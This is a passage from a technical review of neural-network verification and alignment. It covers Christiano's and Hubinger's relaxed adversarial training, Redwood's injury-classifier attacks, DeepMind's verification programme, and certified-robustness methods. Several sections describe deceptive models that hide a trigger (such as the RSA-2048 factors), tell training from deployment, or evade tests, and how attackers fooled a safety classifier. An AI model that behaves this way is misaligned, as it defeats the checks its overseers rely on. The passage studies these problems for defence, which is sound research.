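When the post reappeared on the Alignment Forum a year later, Rohin Shah objected in the comments, and Shah (2019) repeated the objection in *Alignment Newsletter #43*. The need for a specification seemed to him to rule out verification unless it is combined with other methods, because a central point of AI safety is that nobody can write down a good specification of what people want. Passing guarantees from one model to the next seemed possible in theory but very resource-intensive. Most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification, whereas an overseer's judgement takes time and effort. Somebody would also have to extrapolate from the overseer's limited number of answers to all possible inputs. Shah wrote that the post seemed to refer to a specific method for the catastrophe checker, which he did not understand.

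Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only make verification somewhat slower. Shah then guessed that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio gets worse in more complex environments. Christiano doubted that this holds in general. Some properties are easy to satisfy, meaning that a random model has them or that every model has a close neighbour with them. If the behaviour being trained is hard and takes up almost all of the model's capacity, checking an easy property might add little computation. Shah agreed that his own point was not always true and so was not a clear obstruction.

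How much the effort of querying a specification matters depends on what the specification is. If it is a neural network, bound propagation can pass bounds through its layers too and cover the whole input set at once, instead of querying it case by case. A human overseer has no such layers and can judge only one case at a time, so Shah is right about humans. For a learned model of the overseer, Christiano is right that computing the bounds takes only somewhat more computation, but the bounds may be too loose to prove that the network meets the specification. Suppose the specification is 2·ReLU(x1) − 1, which matches the two-neuron network on the square with perturbation 0.4. The plain intervals are [0.2, 1.8] for the specification and [−0.6, 2.6] for the network, so a verifier using them can prove only that the two outputs differ by at most 2.4. Bounds written as expressions in x1 and x2 prove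 that the difference is zero, but this case is easy because both networks are linear on that square. Where many ReLUs switch on and off, the bounds on each network loosen separately.

Shah's remark about extrapolation still applies. People can label only some inputs, so the overseer model must extrapolate to the rest. Even a flawless proof would show only that the new system agrees with the overseer, including on inputs where the overseer is wrong.

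Christiano's argument about slack also applies to the small example. If the requirement at perturbation 0.4 were y > −1 instead of y > 0, the network would satisfy it with a margin of 1.2, and a single pass of plain intervals would prove it, because their lower limit is −0.6. For y > 0 the margin is 0.2, and the same pass fails. A crude method that takes little compute is enough when the margin is large, though deeper networks need larger margins.

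It is less clear that the properties needed for alignment have such margins. A random network never empties a bank account, so "makes no unauthorised payments" is easy in Christiano's sense. But an agent that pays bills must pay when told to and hold back when told not to, and those two requests may differ by a word. The margin is small where useful behaviour is similar to forbidden behaviour, and probably larger for acts that no legitimate task resembles, such as disabling the software that monitors the agent.

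Christiano also relied on developers being able to train models for verification. Cordeiro and colleagues report that this is less straightforward than the machine learning and verification communities assume. Even for simple robustness, researchers have found mismatches between a network's training objective and the property a verifier then checks.

In 2021, Quinn Dougherty returned to the specification problem when asking whether experts in formal verification tools should work on AI safety. Dougherty distinguished three cases. In the first, people write down what safe behaviour is and find a form that a computer can use. In the second, they write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but there is no form that a computer can use, or producing one takes so much effort that nobody does. In the third, they never write it down. Formal verification applies only in the first case. Dougherty was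 pessimistic, and gave a probability of between two thirds and three quarters that the answer was "no".

Shah went further in his summary of the argument, writing that nobody seemed to expect the first case to hold in practice, not even the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose mission is to build provably beneficial systems. Another commenter, who had worked on machine learning for formal verification, thought that most people skilled at verification would do more good working on alignment directly.

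Dougherty did see some value in verifying parts of a system, as a bank might verify its password check but not the rest of its website. The three cases also assume that a person writes the specification. Christiano's first two approaches obtain it by training, so the verifier can compute with it even if nobody can state what it means. This avoids the trilemma but requires trusting the trained overseer. In another post, which Dougherty quotes, Christiano considered it relevant to alignment to work out what contract a component should satisfy, but was "less excited" about getting better at proving that it satisfies one.

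### Descriptions in place of inputs

Work on the relaxed adversary continued longer than work on the other two approaches. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, developed it into a training procedure while working at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. The procedure is meant to guarantee a property he calls acceptability, which, following Christiano, he defines by two conditions: a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average must be good enough, and requiring acceptability must not make a hard task much harder. The definition includes the slack, since honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable.

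Hubinger first calculated how much assurance ordinary testing gives. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all n steps of training and then takes m steps in deployment. If all steps come from the same distribution and every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in deployment is m/(n + m + 1). After a million training steps, that is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand steps of deployment and about 50 per cent for a million. The calculation breaks down if the model can tell training from deployment. A deceptive model would look for a way to do so, and the date might be enough.

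His hardest example, which he takes from Christiano, is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored. An adversary that must produce a concrete input would have to factor the number first. But somebody may publish the factors one day, and the model would then misbehave. A complete verifier has the same problem as the adversary, because its counterexample would have to contain the factors. Bound propagation would very likely fail to certify the model, because its bounds would allow the neuron that signals a correct factorisation to switch on, and computing those bounds doesn't require the factors. However, it would also fail to certify a harmless model whose trigger no input can satisfy.

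Christiano's remedy was to let the adversary describe the input, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. If the model misbehaves on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily, but behaving acceptably on all pseudo-inputs must still be easy enough for a model. In the two-neuron network, the pair (0.2, 0.2) serves as a pseudo-input, and training towards the equivalent 2·ReLU(x1) − 1 would leave the adversary none on which the network misbehaves.

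Some descriptions are unfair. No model could hold out against "a distribution over inputs that would cause it to want to kill everyone", and Christiano wanted to forbid descriptions of that sort. Hubinger preferred to weight each description by how likely it is to come true. He approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment by the largest value, over all descriptions α, of

P(input fits α) × P(model misbehaves, given that the input fits α).

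A description that fits one input in a million can then contribute at most one in a million, however badly the model behaves on those inputs.

The product of the two probabilities is the probability that an input fits the description and the model misbehaves on it. It can understate the total risk but never exceed it, so it is no longer a certificate, whereas a sound verifier can only err towards caution. An amplified version of the model has to judge the two probabilities, because nobody calculates them from the weights, so that version must be trustworthy and understand the model very well.

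Hubinger concluded that the approach depends on transparency, which shifted the difficulty from a missing formula to understanding a network's internal workings. He thought the most critical condition for success was the existence of a competitive model that the overseer could become confident was low-risk. The overseer starts out uncertain, so an opaque model fails the test even if it is harmless, much as the two-neuron network fails under plain intervals. He suggested inspecting trained models, rewarding transparency during training and choosing more transparent architectures. He wrote that the approach has little chance of working if no such method exists.

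### The Redwood experiment

Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation, tried the unrelaxed form of adversarial training on a language task in 2022. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance matters, from high-stakes ones, where the worst case matters. Ziegler credits Christiano with this division of the alignment problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022).

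The task was to add one sentence to a three-sentence story without introducing an injury to anyone. Injuries stood in for catastrophes. The team did not change the model that wrote the sentences. They trained a classifier with 304 million parameters to reject any that introduced an injury, and the system could draw new sentences until one passed. The classifier was a learned substitute for a human judge, as in Christiano's first approach, but the team used it as a filter and did not prove anything about the writing model.

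Attackers then looked for injurious sentences that the classifier let through. Some people worked unaided, others used a tool that suggested changes of wording, and automatic paraphrasing supplied further examples. The attackers could use any sentence, including ones the writing model would hardly ever produce. This made their job easier and is a mild relaxation in Christiano's sense.

The strict threshold rejected more than half of all proposed sentences. Even so, human raters preferred the unfiltered sentences only about 51 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. About 2.5 per cent of the original data contained injuries. With the strict threshold and no adversarial training, an estimated 0.003 per cent of the filtered output contained injuries. Adversarial training lowered the estimate to 0.002 per cent, a difference well within the error bars.

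Deliberate attacks gave less reassuring results. Finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would have required labelling about 30,000 sentences, which would have cost about $10,000. A contractor using the rewriting tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. After the team added several thousand adversarial examples to the training data, the same attack took 26 minutes. The team later added a note to its announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for "somewhat weak results".

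The experiment supports Christiano on one point, because enforcing a property with plenty of slack reduced quality very little. The slack cut random failures by a factor of about 800, but a person could still find failures in a quarter of an hour, and adversarial training only doubled that time. One of the researchers pointed out that 4,900 labels from tool-assisted attacks are few for a model of that size, and expected larger models to learn more from each example. The classifier is tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence of what the same method would achieve now, but they do show that a very low failure rate on ordinary inputs can fall far short of a guarantee.

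### What became of the proposal

The Redwood team regarded relaxed adversarial training as the more powerful method and hoped its own work would help to develop it. Researchers have since trained language models against adversaries that alter the models' internal activations, a method called latent adversarial training. This can make models harder to attack but proves nothing about them. Christiano considered a similar method in 2018, in which the adversary would control part of a model's internal computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, plans to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically and to train the model until a robust estimate is acceptably small.

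These projects used the relaxed adversary but did not pursue the idea of proving that a fast model agrees with a slow, trusted one. That idea is the part of the proposal closest to what existing verifiers do. The competition's specification language has been able to express such a property since 2026, but the networks are still far too large to verify. Redwood's injury classifier, which judged a single kind of harm in four-sentence stories, had 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in the 2026 competition's transformer benchmark.

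## DeepMind's plan to extend verification beyond robustness

A year after Christiano's post, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a plan for moving from proofs about pixels to proofs of more useful properties. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) defined a bug, as programmers do, as any behaviour that departs from the specification. They proposed to search for such departures, train networks to avoid them and prove that none remained. Their research programme reflects the stepping-stone view. They were building the tools themselves, and they wrote that small changes to images had been an "excellent testbed" for developing the methods.

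DeepMind's plan had four directions. The first was to use AI systems to help test and verify other AI systems, because verifiers would become harder to design as models grew more complex. The second was to give engineers public tools that are easy to use. The third was to move research on from image perturbations to properties that matter directly in the real world. The fourth was to have systems learn specifications from partial human descriptions and from feedback, since people often can't state correct behaviour precisely.

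The plan covered only input-output properties. Within that limit, two of the group's papers show how far the third direction got.

### Energy, labels and sums

Most earlier verifiers could handle only specifications that are linear in the network's outputs, such as "the score for cat minus the score for dog is positive". In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) extended verification to nonlinear specifications and tried it on three properties.

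The first came from physics. A network with 120 parameters predicts where a swinging pendulum will be a tenth of a second later and how fast it will be moving. Friction drains energy from the pendulum, so the predicted state must never have more energy than the current one:

E(next state) ≤ E(current state), where E = mgh + ½ml²ω²

Here m is the mass, l the length, g the gravitational acceleration, h the height and ω the angular velocity. The obstacle is the ω² term, which Qin and colleagues enclosed between the curve itself and a straight line above it. If ω lies between 1 and 3, for example, ω² never exceeds 4ω − 3. At ω = 2 the line gives 5 and the square is 4, so the line is too high by 1. If ω lies between 1.9 and 2.1, the corresponding line is too high by at most 0.01. The maximum error grows with the square of the interval's width, so the method works well only on small input sets.

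The team checked the property in a small region around each test point, about a centimetre in position and 0.2 radians per second in velocity. A brute-force search over a fine grid found that the property held throughout the region for 74 per cent of the points. The verifier proved it for 70 per cent and ran about ten times faster than the search. In the regions around the other 26 per cent, the network sometimes predicted a gain in energy that had no source.

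The first network was trained to predict the next state, with an added penalty for getting the energy wrong. A second network, trained only to predict the next state, was slightly more accurate on the ordinary test, with an average error of 0.054 against the first network's 0.072. But in regions three times as wide, the verifier proved the property around 64 per cent of points for the first network and 35 per cent for the second. When each network predicted 200 steps in a row, the first one's pendulum came to rest, as a real one would, while the second one's kept swinging. This is good evidence that checking a specification can reveal problems that don't show up in test accuracy.

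The second property concerned labels. Mistaking a cat for a dog is usually less serious than mistaking it for a truck, so Qin and colleagues assigned a distance d(i, j) to each pair of labels and required that

Σ_j d(i, j) · P(j | x) ≤ 0.23

where i is the true label and P(j | x) is the probability that the network gives to label j. They took the distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Two animals, or two vehicles, are at most 0.22 apart, and an animal and a vehicle are at least 0.26 apart. The verifier proved the property around 93.5 per cent of test images for one network with 860,000 parameters and 84.3 per cent for another.

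Those figures are less impressive than they look. According to the paper's table of distances, a network that ignored the image and gave all ten labels equal probability would satisfy the requirement on every picture, since its expected distance never exceeds 0.23. A network that was 80 per cent sure a cat was a truck and 20 per cent sure it was a cat would also satisfy it (0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224). The formula, though precise, doesn't quite capture what its designers intended.

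The third property required a program that reads and adds handwritten digits to have an expected error of at most 1 in the sum of two digits. For a network of 15,880 parameters and pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, verification left fewer than 1.5 per cent of cases undecided, with neither a proof nor a counterexample. In a further experiment that varied the number of digits, the undecided share was higher for two digits, at 4.2 per cent, and rose to 14.1 per cent for three and 26.1 per cent for four. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the separate readings, and each multiplication loosens the bound.

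All three properties go beyond requiring that the label stay the same, but each is still verified only on small regions around test points. Qin and colleagues wanted to cover all "reasonable" inputs, but they used these regions because they could not define that set, even for handwritten digits.

### A limit on output length

Language models produce their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feed each token back in before choosing the next. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, looked for a property of such a sequence that anybody could write down, and chose its length:

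ℓ(x) ≤ K for every x in S

where ℓ(x) is the number of steps the model takes on input x before it produces its end marker. An attacker who can make outputs run on can waste a company's computing power. The team altered inputs to a translation system and found one six-token sentence whose altered version produced 312 tokens.

The verifier tries to prove that the output ends within K steps by searching for a counterexample. At each step the model outputs the token with the highest score, so it continues only if some other token scores higher than the end marker. The verifier copies the model once for each of the K steps and uses a solver to search for an input on which this happens every time. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the output must end within K steps. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for every token at every step to represent the choice of token, which makes the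 search exact but computationally intensive.

Wang and colleagues ran the solver on a small network that reads pictures of one to three digits and lists the digits, to check whether a perturbation could make the list longer than the correct one. For small perturbations, the solver proved that this could not happen, but for larger ones it often exceeded its limit of 30 minutes per image. They attacked the translation system but did not try to verify it. Its layers had 1,024 units, compared with 32 in the digit reader.

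The method brought verification closer to covering a model's behavior, because it applies to a series of outputs that depend on one another. In practice, though, the K-token limit hardly needs a proof. A counter that stops the model after K tokens enforces the same limit on a model of any size, although it may cut a sentence in half.

### The analogy with software

Pushmeet Kohli, who led the group, defended its approach in an interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (2019). He argued that machine learning faces the same underlying problem as ordinary software. Windows used to crash often, and decades of work on testing and formal verification made crashes rare. Theory had looked discouraging for software too, because no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop (the undecidability of the halting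 problem). Engineers nevertheless have good tools for proving that many of the programs they care about will stop.

Kohli even thought that neural networks might be easier to verify than ordinary programs in one respect, because they repeat a few simple operations instead of using many different ones. Abstract interpretation, a standard method for verifying software, follows a whole set of possible values through a program rather than a single input. Bound propagation does the same for a network.

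Wiblin objected that a faulty copy of Windows stops, whereas a faulty AI system may carry on and do something unintended. Kohli answered that ordinary programs also fail by not stopping. That reply seems weak, because a program stuck in a loop is not pursuing anything. Kohli thought that deciding what to verify was a more critical problem than the algorithms. "You can only verify what you can specify", he said. For a very general AI system, he added, it was unclear what language people could use to express what they want.

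Rohin Shah liked the analogy but doubted that it extends to advanced AI. In the Alignment Newsletter he compared advanced AI with traffic lights. Mistakes can be extremely harmful in both cases, but he guessed that engineers can write down the safety constraints for a traffic light, while nobody can formally specify what we want from advanced AI. He thought this made advanced AI different in kind from earlier problems and suspected that Kohli would disagree, though he wasn't sure why.

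Software methods differ a great deal in how much of a specification they need:

| Method | What someone has to write down | Nearest equivalent for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full functional verification | Everything the program should do | Proof that a network matches a complete reference |
| Program synthesis (a computer writes a program to fit a specification) | Everything, because the search may exploit any gap | Training |
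| Termination analysis | Only "it stops" | The proof about output length |
| Abstract interpretation | One property, often a general one such as "never divides by zero" | Bound propagation |
| Property-based testing | A few properties that should always hold | Adversarial testing |
| Fuzzing (feeding a program odd inputs) | A sign of failure, such as a crash | Automated attacks on a model |

Most of these methods need very little specification. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of Hypothesis, a testing library used by about a million developers, describes how the library checks individual properties directly against the code without a specification. In a comment on Dougherty's *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a researcher on testing tools similarly argued that writing safety properties in code is useful even without proofs, because a computer can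 then search for counterexamples.

Shah's traffic light example needs only a partial specification. The rule "Never show green in two crossing directions" doesn't specify how to keep traffic moving, but it suffices because it covers nearly all the ways a traffic light can kill someone. So Kohli is right that verification doesn't have to wait for a complete account of good behaviour. It is harder to tell whether a short list of properties can cover the dangerous failures of a system that can do many different things.

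The second row of the table shows another difference. A programmer who writes a sorting function intends it to sort, even if the specification is incomplete, but an automatic search has no such intention. Shah gave the example of a student who specifies only that each item in the output must be smaller than the next, and gets a program that returns an empty list. The equal-probability classifier would pass the label test in the same way. A pendulum model that always predicted a pendulum at rest at its lowest point would never violate the energy rule, and a captioning model that produced no text would satisfy every length limit.

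Training on data normally prevents a network from satisfying the proved properties while being useless, because a useless network fits the examples badly. Kohli described the examples as another partial specification. Together, the data and a few proved properties constrain a network much more than either does alone. On inputs unlike the training data, however, only the proved properties apply, and those are the situations for which people want an alignment guarantee.

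### The four directions since 2019

The group had already begun work on the first direction, learned verifiers. In Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues' *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (2018), one network performs the task and a second, trained alongside it, computes a limit on how badly the first can violate the property. AI now also helps by writing verifiers, as a programming agent did for Vibecheck.

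Other researchers train models to check reasoning instead of networks. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) works out how many examples a model needs to learn to spot the first faulty step in an argument. Under strong assumptions, the learned checker accepts no faulty argument on most problems, which is a weaker guarantee than a certificate. It is safer to let the AI search for a proof and have a small conventional program check it. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes CLEVER, a test in which language models write code and prove it correct in Lean, a proof checker. The models of the time all struggled, but that is weak evidence about how well those of late 2026 would do.

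Of the plan's directions, public tools have succeeded most clearly, though mostly outside DeepMind. The company's own library, *jax_verify*, offered about ten methods through one simple interface. The user supplies a network and limits on its inputs, and the library returns limits on its outputs. It included work that the group published in 2020 and 2021. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the project dates to October 2020 and its last recorded change was in August 2023. Google DeepMind archived it in October 2024. By then the competition and its verifiers already provided much of the standardisation that DeepMind had called for in the plan.

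The group itself stayed with input-output properties for at least two more years. According to the abstract of a 2021 talk, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, the team had developed new algorithms, but making proofs both tight and scalable remained a challenge. By June 2019, Kohli had also taken charge of DeepMind's science programme, whose projects included predicting protein structures.

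Broader specifications, the third direction, have become much easier to express. Qin and colleagues had to work out a relaxation for each kind of formula, whereas the competition's current specification language accepts nonlinear arithmetic directly. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extended the leading method beyond ReLU networks. Researchers have been slower to find properties worth expressing. In slides for NIST, the American standards agency, Aleksander Madry, whose work helped establish robust training, called the lack of a proper specification the overarching challenge. The abstract of a February 2026 talk, *Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, still attributes many difficulties in assessing robustness to the lack of explicit specifications.

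Only the fourth direction, learned specifications, would answer Shah, but the 2019 plan covered it in two sentences. When a newsletter reader asked whether there were further details, Shah knew of none. Language models have since made part of the idea practical, because they can read a specification in ordinary language. In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026), a model receives a program's input, its output and a description of what the program should do, and judges whether the output is correct. The researchers chose this method because it is hard for language models to produce the correct output themselves for comparison. The researchers also use several inputs of each type, since a single verdict may be wrong by chance.

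Such a judge is useful for testing. Another commenter on Dougherty's post favoured testing with learned models of safety properties that are good but not perfect. A proof would also need bounds on the judge, as with Christiano's overseer model, and a language model used as the judge would be far larger than any network in the 2026 competition.

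## Certified training and randomized smoothing on images

Christiano's proposal and DeepMind's plan both relied on developers being able to train networks that are easy to verify. Most research on training such networks has studied local robustness on small images.

Certified training began as a way out of the arms race that Kolter and Wong (2017) describe in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Researchers kept publishing defences against adversarial examples, and others kept breaking them. Defensive distillation, for example, worked until Carlini and Wagner found attacks that defeated it. Kolter and Wong concluded that only a guarantee against every attack of a stated size would make a classifier robust. They wanted training itself to produce networks that a verifier could certify, because ordinary training produces networks that are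 easy to fool and so have no robustness to prove.

### Training on the bound

Ordinary training runs the network on an example, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Certified training adjusts the weights in the same way, but computes the loss on the worst output that the verifier cannot rule out. For each training image, bound propagation finds lower and upper limits on every class score over all permitted perturbations. The worst output combines the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limit for each of the others.

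The two-neuron network from the first section shows the effect if one of its weights, t, is adjustable:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + t·x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − t·x2)
y = h1 + h2 − 1

The original network has t = 1. On the square around (1, 0) with perturbation 0.4, both ReLUs stay active for any t between 0 and 1, so y always equals 2x1 − 1. Ordinary training on these inputs therefore doesn't push t in either direction. But the interval method's lower bound on y is 0.2 − 0.8t. With the common loss ln(1 + e^(−y)), the loss on that bound is 1.04 at t = 1 and 0.60 at t = 0. Training on the bound pushes t towards zero, where intervals are exact, without changing the network's output on the square.

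Larger networks are less obliging, because intervals widen from layer to layer. If training starts with the full perturbation, the limits can be so wide that the loss gives little useful guidance. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind found a way to stabilise the process, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe. The training loss is

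κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the bounds)

Training may begin with a few passes through the data on the ordinary loss alone. The perturbation then grows to its final size over hundreds of passes, while κ falls from 1 to 0. Later researchers often dropped the gradual change in κ as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found that it improves results considerably.

### Why looser bounds train better networks

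Gowal's method uses plain intervals. Kolter and Wong had used straight-line bounds on each ReLU, which are tighter and turn the search for the worst case into a linear program. Solving such a program for every image at every training step would take far too long. But every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any admissible solution gives a valid bound on the first, so an exact solution is unnecessary. Kolter and Wong showed that their dual has almost the same form as the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training, so computing a bound takes only a few extra passes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained a classifier with a provable error below 8.4 per cent when each pixel may change by up to 0.1 of its range.

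Raghunathan and colleagues had released another method a few days earlier, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). It bounds how steeply the difference between two class scores can change anywhere near the image. In a network with one hidden layer, this slope depends on the input only through which neurons are active. The method lets an imaginary adversary set those activities freely, much as Christiano's relaxed adversary sets hidden values. The resulting problem is still hard, but semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming to matrices, gives a usable upper limit. For the two-neuron network this kind of reasoning is exact, since no pattern of active neurons lets a perturbation of ε lower y by more than 2ε. It did less well on MNIST, where Kolter and Wong put its guaranteed error at 35 per cent.

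Raghunathan and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the ordinary loss plus a weighted loss on adversarial examples. This network appeared robust, but their certificate was much too loose to confirm it. Of the five networks they compared, only the one trained with the certificate was both robust and had a reasonably tight bound.

Intervals, the loosest of the three relaxations, have given the best training results, although one might expect the tightest to do so. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse results. To explain this, they cite Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. For example, a common rule gives the line below a ReLU a slope of 1 if the neuron's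 range extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. If a tiny change in the weights moves the range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the line's value at −1 jumps from 0 to −1 and the loss can jump with it, whereas interval limits change gradually.

Training on intervals also puts more pressure on the weights. In the example with t, a tight bound is 0.2 for every t, so training on it would leave t unchanged. Melis and colleagues cite a result by Mao and colleagues that interval training, unlike other methods, produces networks in which intervals lose less precision. But too much of this pressure reduces ordinary accuracy.

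The paradox applies only to training, since verifiers still use tight bounds on the finished network. It may also be temporary. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) mentions recent attempts to remove the optimisation problem and evidence that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more.

Most current methods reduce the pressure by also using adversarial attacks in training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on the bounds and the loss on an adversarial example. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole permitted region. Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but training doesn't have to be sound as long as a sound verifier checks the result.

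De Palma added a teacher network trained only against attacks. A second network of the same architecture, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's internal features while also training on bounds. With pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, the teacher withstood attack on 73.3 per cent of test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2 per cent of the first 500. The student withstood attack on 70.7 per cent, and the verifier certified 64.4 per cent of the same 500. With changes of up to 8/255, the verifier certified none for the teacher and 35.8 per cent for the student. The two networks are the same size and withstood attack at similar rates at 2/255, so the difference in how many images could be certified comes from training.

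### Scores on CIFAR-10

Researchers compare these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. It can't be lower than certified accuracy, because no permitted attack can change the network's answer on a certified image.

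All figures in the table below are percentages. Those for SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-Dist (De Palma's method) are De Palma's averages over several runs. The others come from Melis and colleagues, whose own method, AD-CERT, trains the student to imitate its teacher's output probabilities. The first row gives results for the 2018 interval method with more careful recent tuning, so they are higher than they would have been in 2018.

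| Method | Ordinary accuracy (2/255) | Under attack | Certified | Ordinary accuracy (8/255) | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training (2018, retuned) | 67.5 | not given | 56.0 | 48.5 | not given | 35.3 |
| SortNet (2022) | 67.7 | not given | 56.9 | 54.8 | not given | 40.4 |
| SABR (2023) | 79.4 | 68.3 | 63.5 | 52.3 | 36.0 | 35.2 |
| MTL-IBP (2024) | 79.9 | 68.7 | 63.2 | 54.2 | 36.1 | 35.1 |
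| CC-Dist (February 2026) | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| AD-CERT (June 2026) | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| AD-CERT's teacher, trained only against attacks | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |

Since the interval method, certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen by nine points and ordinary accuracy by about twelve. At 8/255, ReLU networks have gained half a point in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled, and that well-tuned versions of the oldest methods are still among the best there. They also criticise the common practice of tuning a method on the test images used to score it. Every method did worse when they tuned on separate images, so published scores are probably somewhat too high.

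The networks' robustness, rather than the verifier, now limits the scores at 8/255. AD-CERT's network withstands attack on 36.7 per cent of images and has certificates for 35.8 per cent, so a perfect verifier could add less than one point. Even the teacher withstands attack on only 42 per cent of images. Certified training also lowered ordinary accuracy by 20 points compared with the teacher, about twice the loss at 2/255. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with changes of only 1/255, De Palma's method reached 28.6 per cent ordinary accuracy and 14.1 per cent certified accuracy.

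SortNet's higher score at 8/255 comes from a different architecture. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The two-neuron network has a constant of 2 when changes are measured by the largest coordinate. At (1, 0), where y = 1, this shows without bound propagation that the answer stays yes for any perturbation below 0.5. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), nearly every standard network has a Lipschitz constant, except those with attention layers, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. SortNet's six layers for CIFAR-10, with 5,120 units each, fix the constant in advance, as *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes. One ordinary run then gives both the answer and its certificate.

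Extra training data has also helped a little. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 41.8 per cent certified accuracy at 8/255 for a SortNet trained with additional generated images. That is higher than any certified score in the table at that perturbation size, including those from 2026. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this size.

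### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is another way to get a certificate, and it leaves the network unchanged. To classify an image, it makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so an answer with a large majority remains the most common.

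Cohen and colleagues made this precise in 2019. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe their approach as the best-performing way to calculate such certificates. Suppose that the leading class A wins at least a share pA of the votes and that no other class wins more than pB. The majority answer then stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below

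R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The formula is based on the least favourable network that fits the votes. That network classifies every point on one side of a flat boundary as A, and the perturbation moves the cloud straight towards the other side. After a move of length r, A's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and B's is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, both shares equal one half when r is 0.64. Real networks are usually more favourable than this. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack to the formula not using limits on how fast a network's output can change.

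Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works with almost any architecture, and the runs can proceed in parallel. But each certificate needs many runs and holds only with high probability, because the vote shares are estimated from a sample. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9 per cent confident only that pA exceeds 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would rise only to about 1.9.

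The bigger weakness for per-pixel perturbations is that Euclidean length grows with the number of pixels. If each of d values may change by ε, the perturbation can have length ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.64 covers changes of just under 3/255 in every value at once. Covering 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74. At σ = 0.5, about 99.975 per cent of the noisy copies would have to agree to certify that radius. For a photograph with 150,528 values, VGGNet-16's input size, a radius of 0.64 covers less than half of one brightness step in every value. More noise gives a larger radius only if the network can still recognise the picture.

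Lipschitz networks designed for Euclidean distance have the same problem. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with 70.6 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Its accuracy fell to 21.0 per cent when attackers could change every value by up to 8/255. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales networks of this kind to billions of parameters, many times the size of anything in the verification competition. Size therefore does not always prevent certification, at least for architectures whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance, but these certificates, too, are for Euclidean perturbations.

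### Do small perturbations matter?
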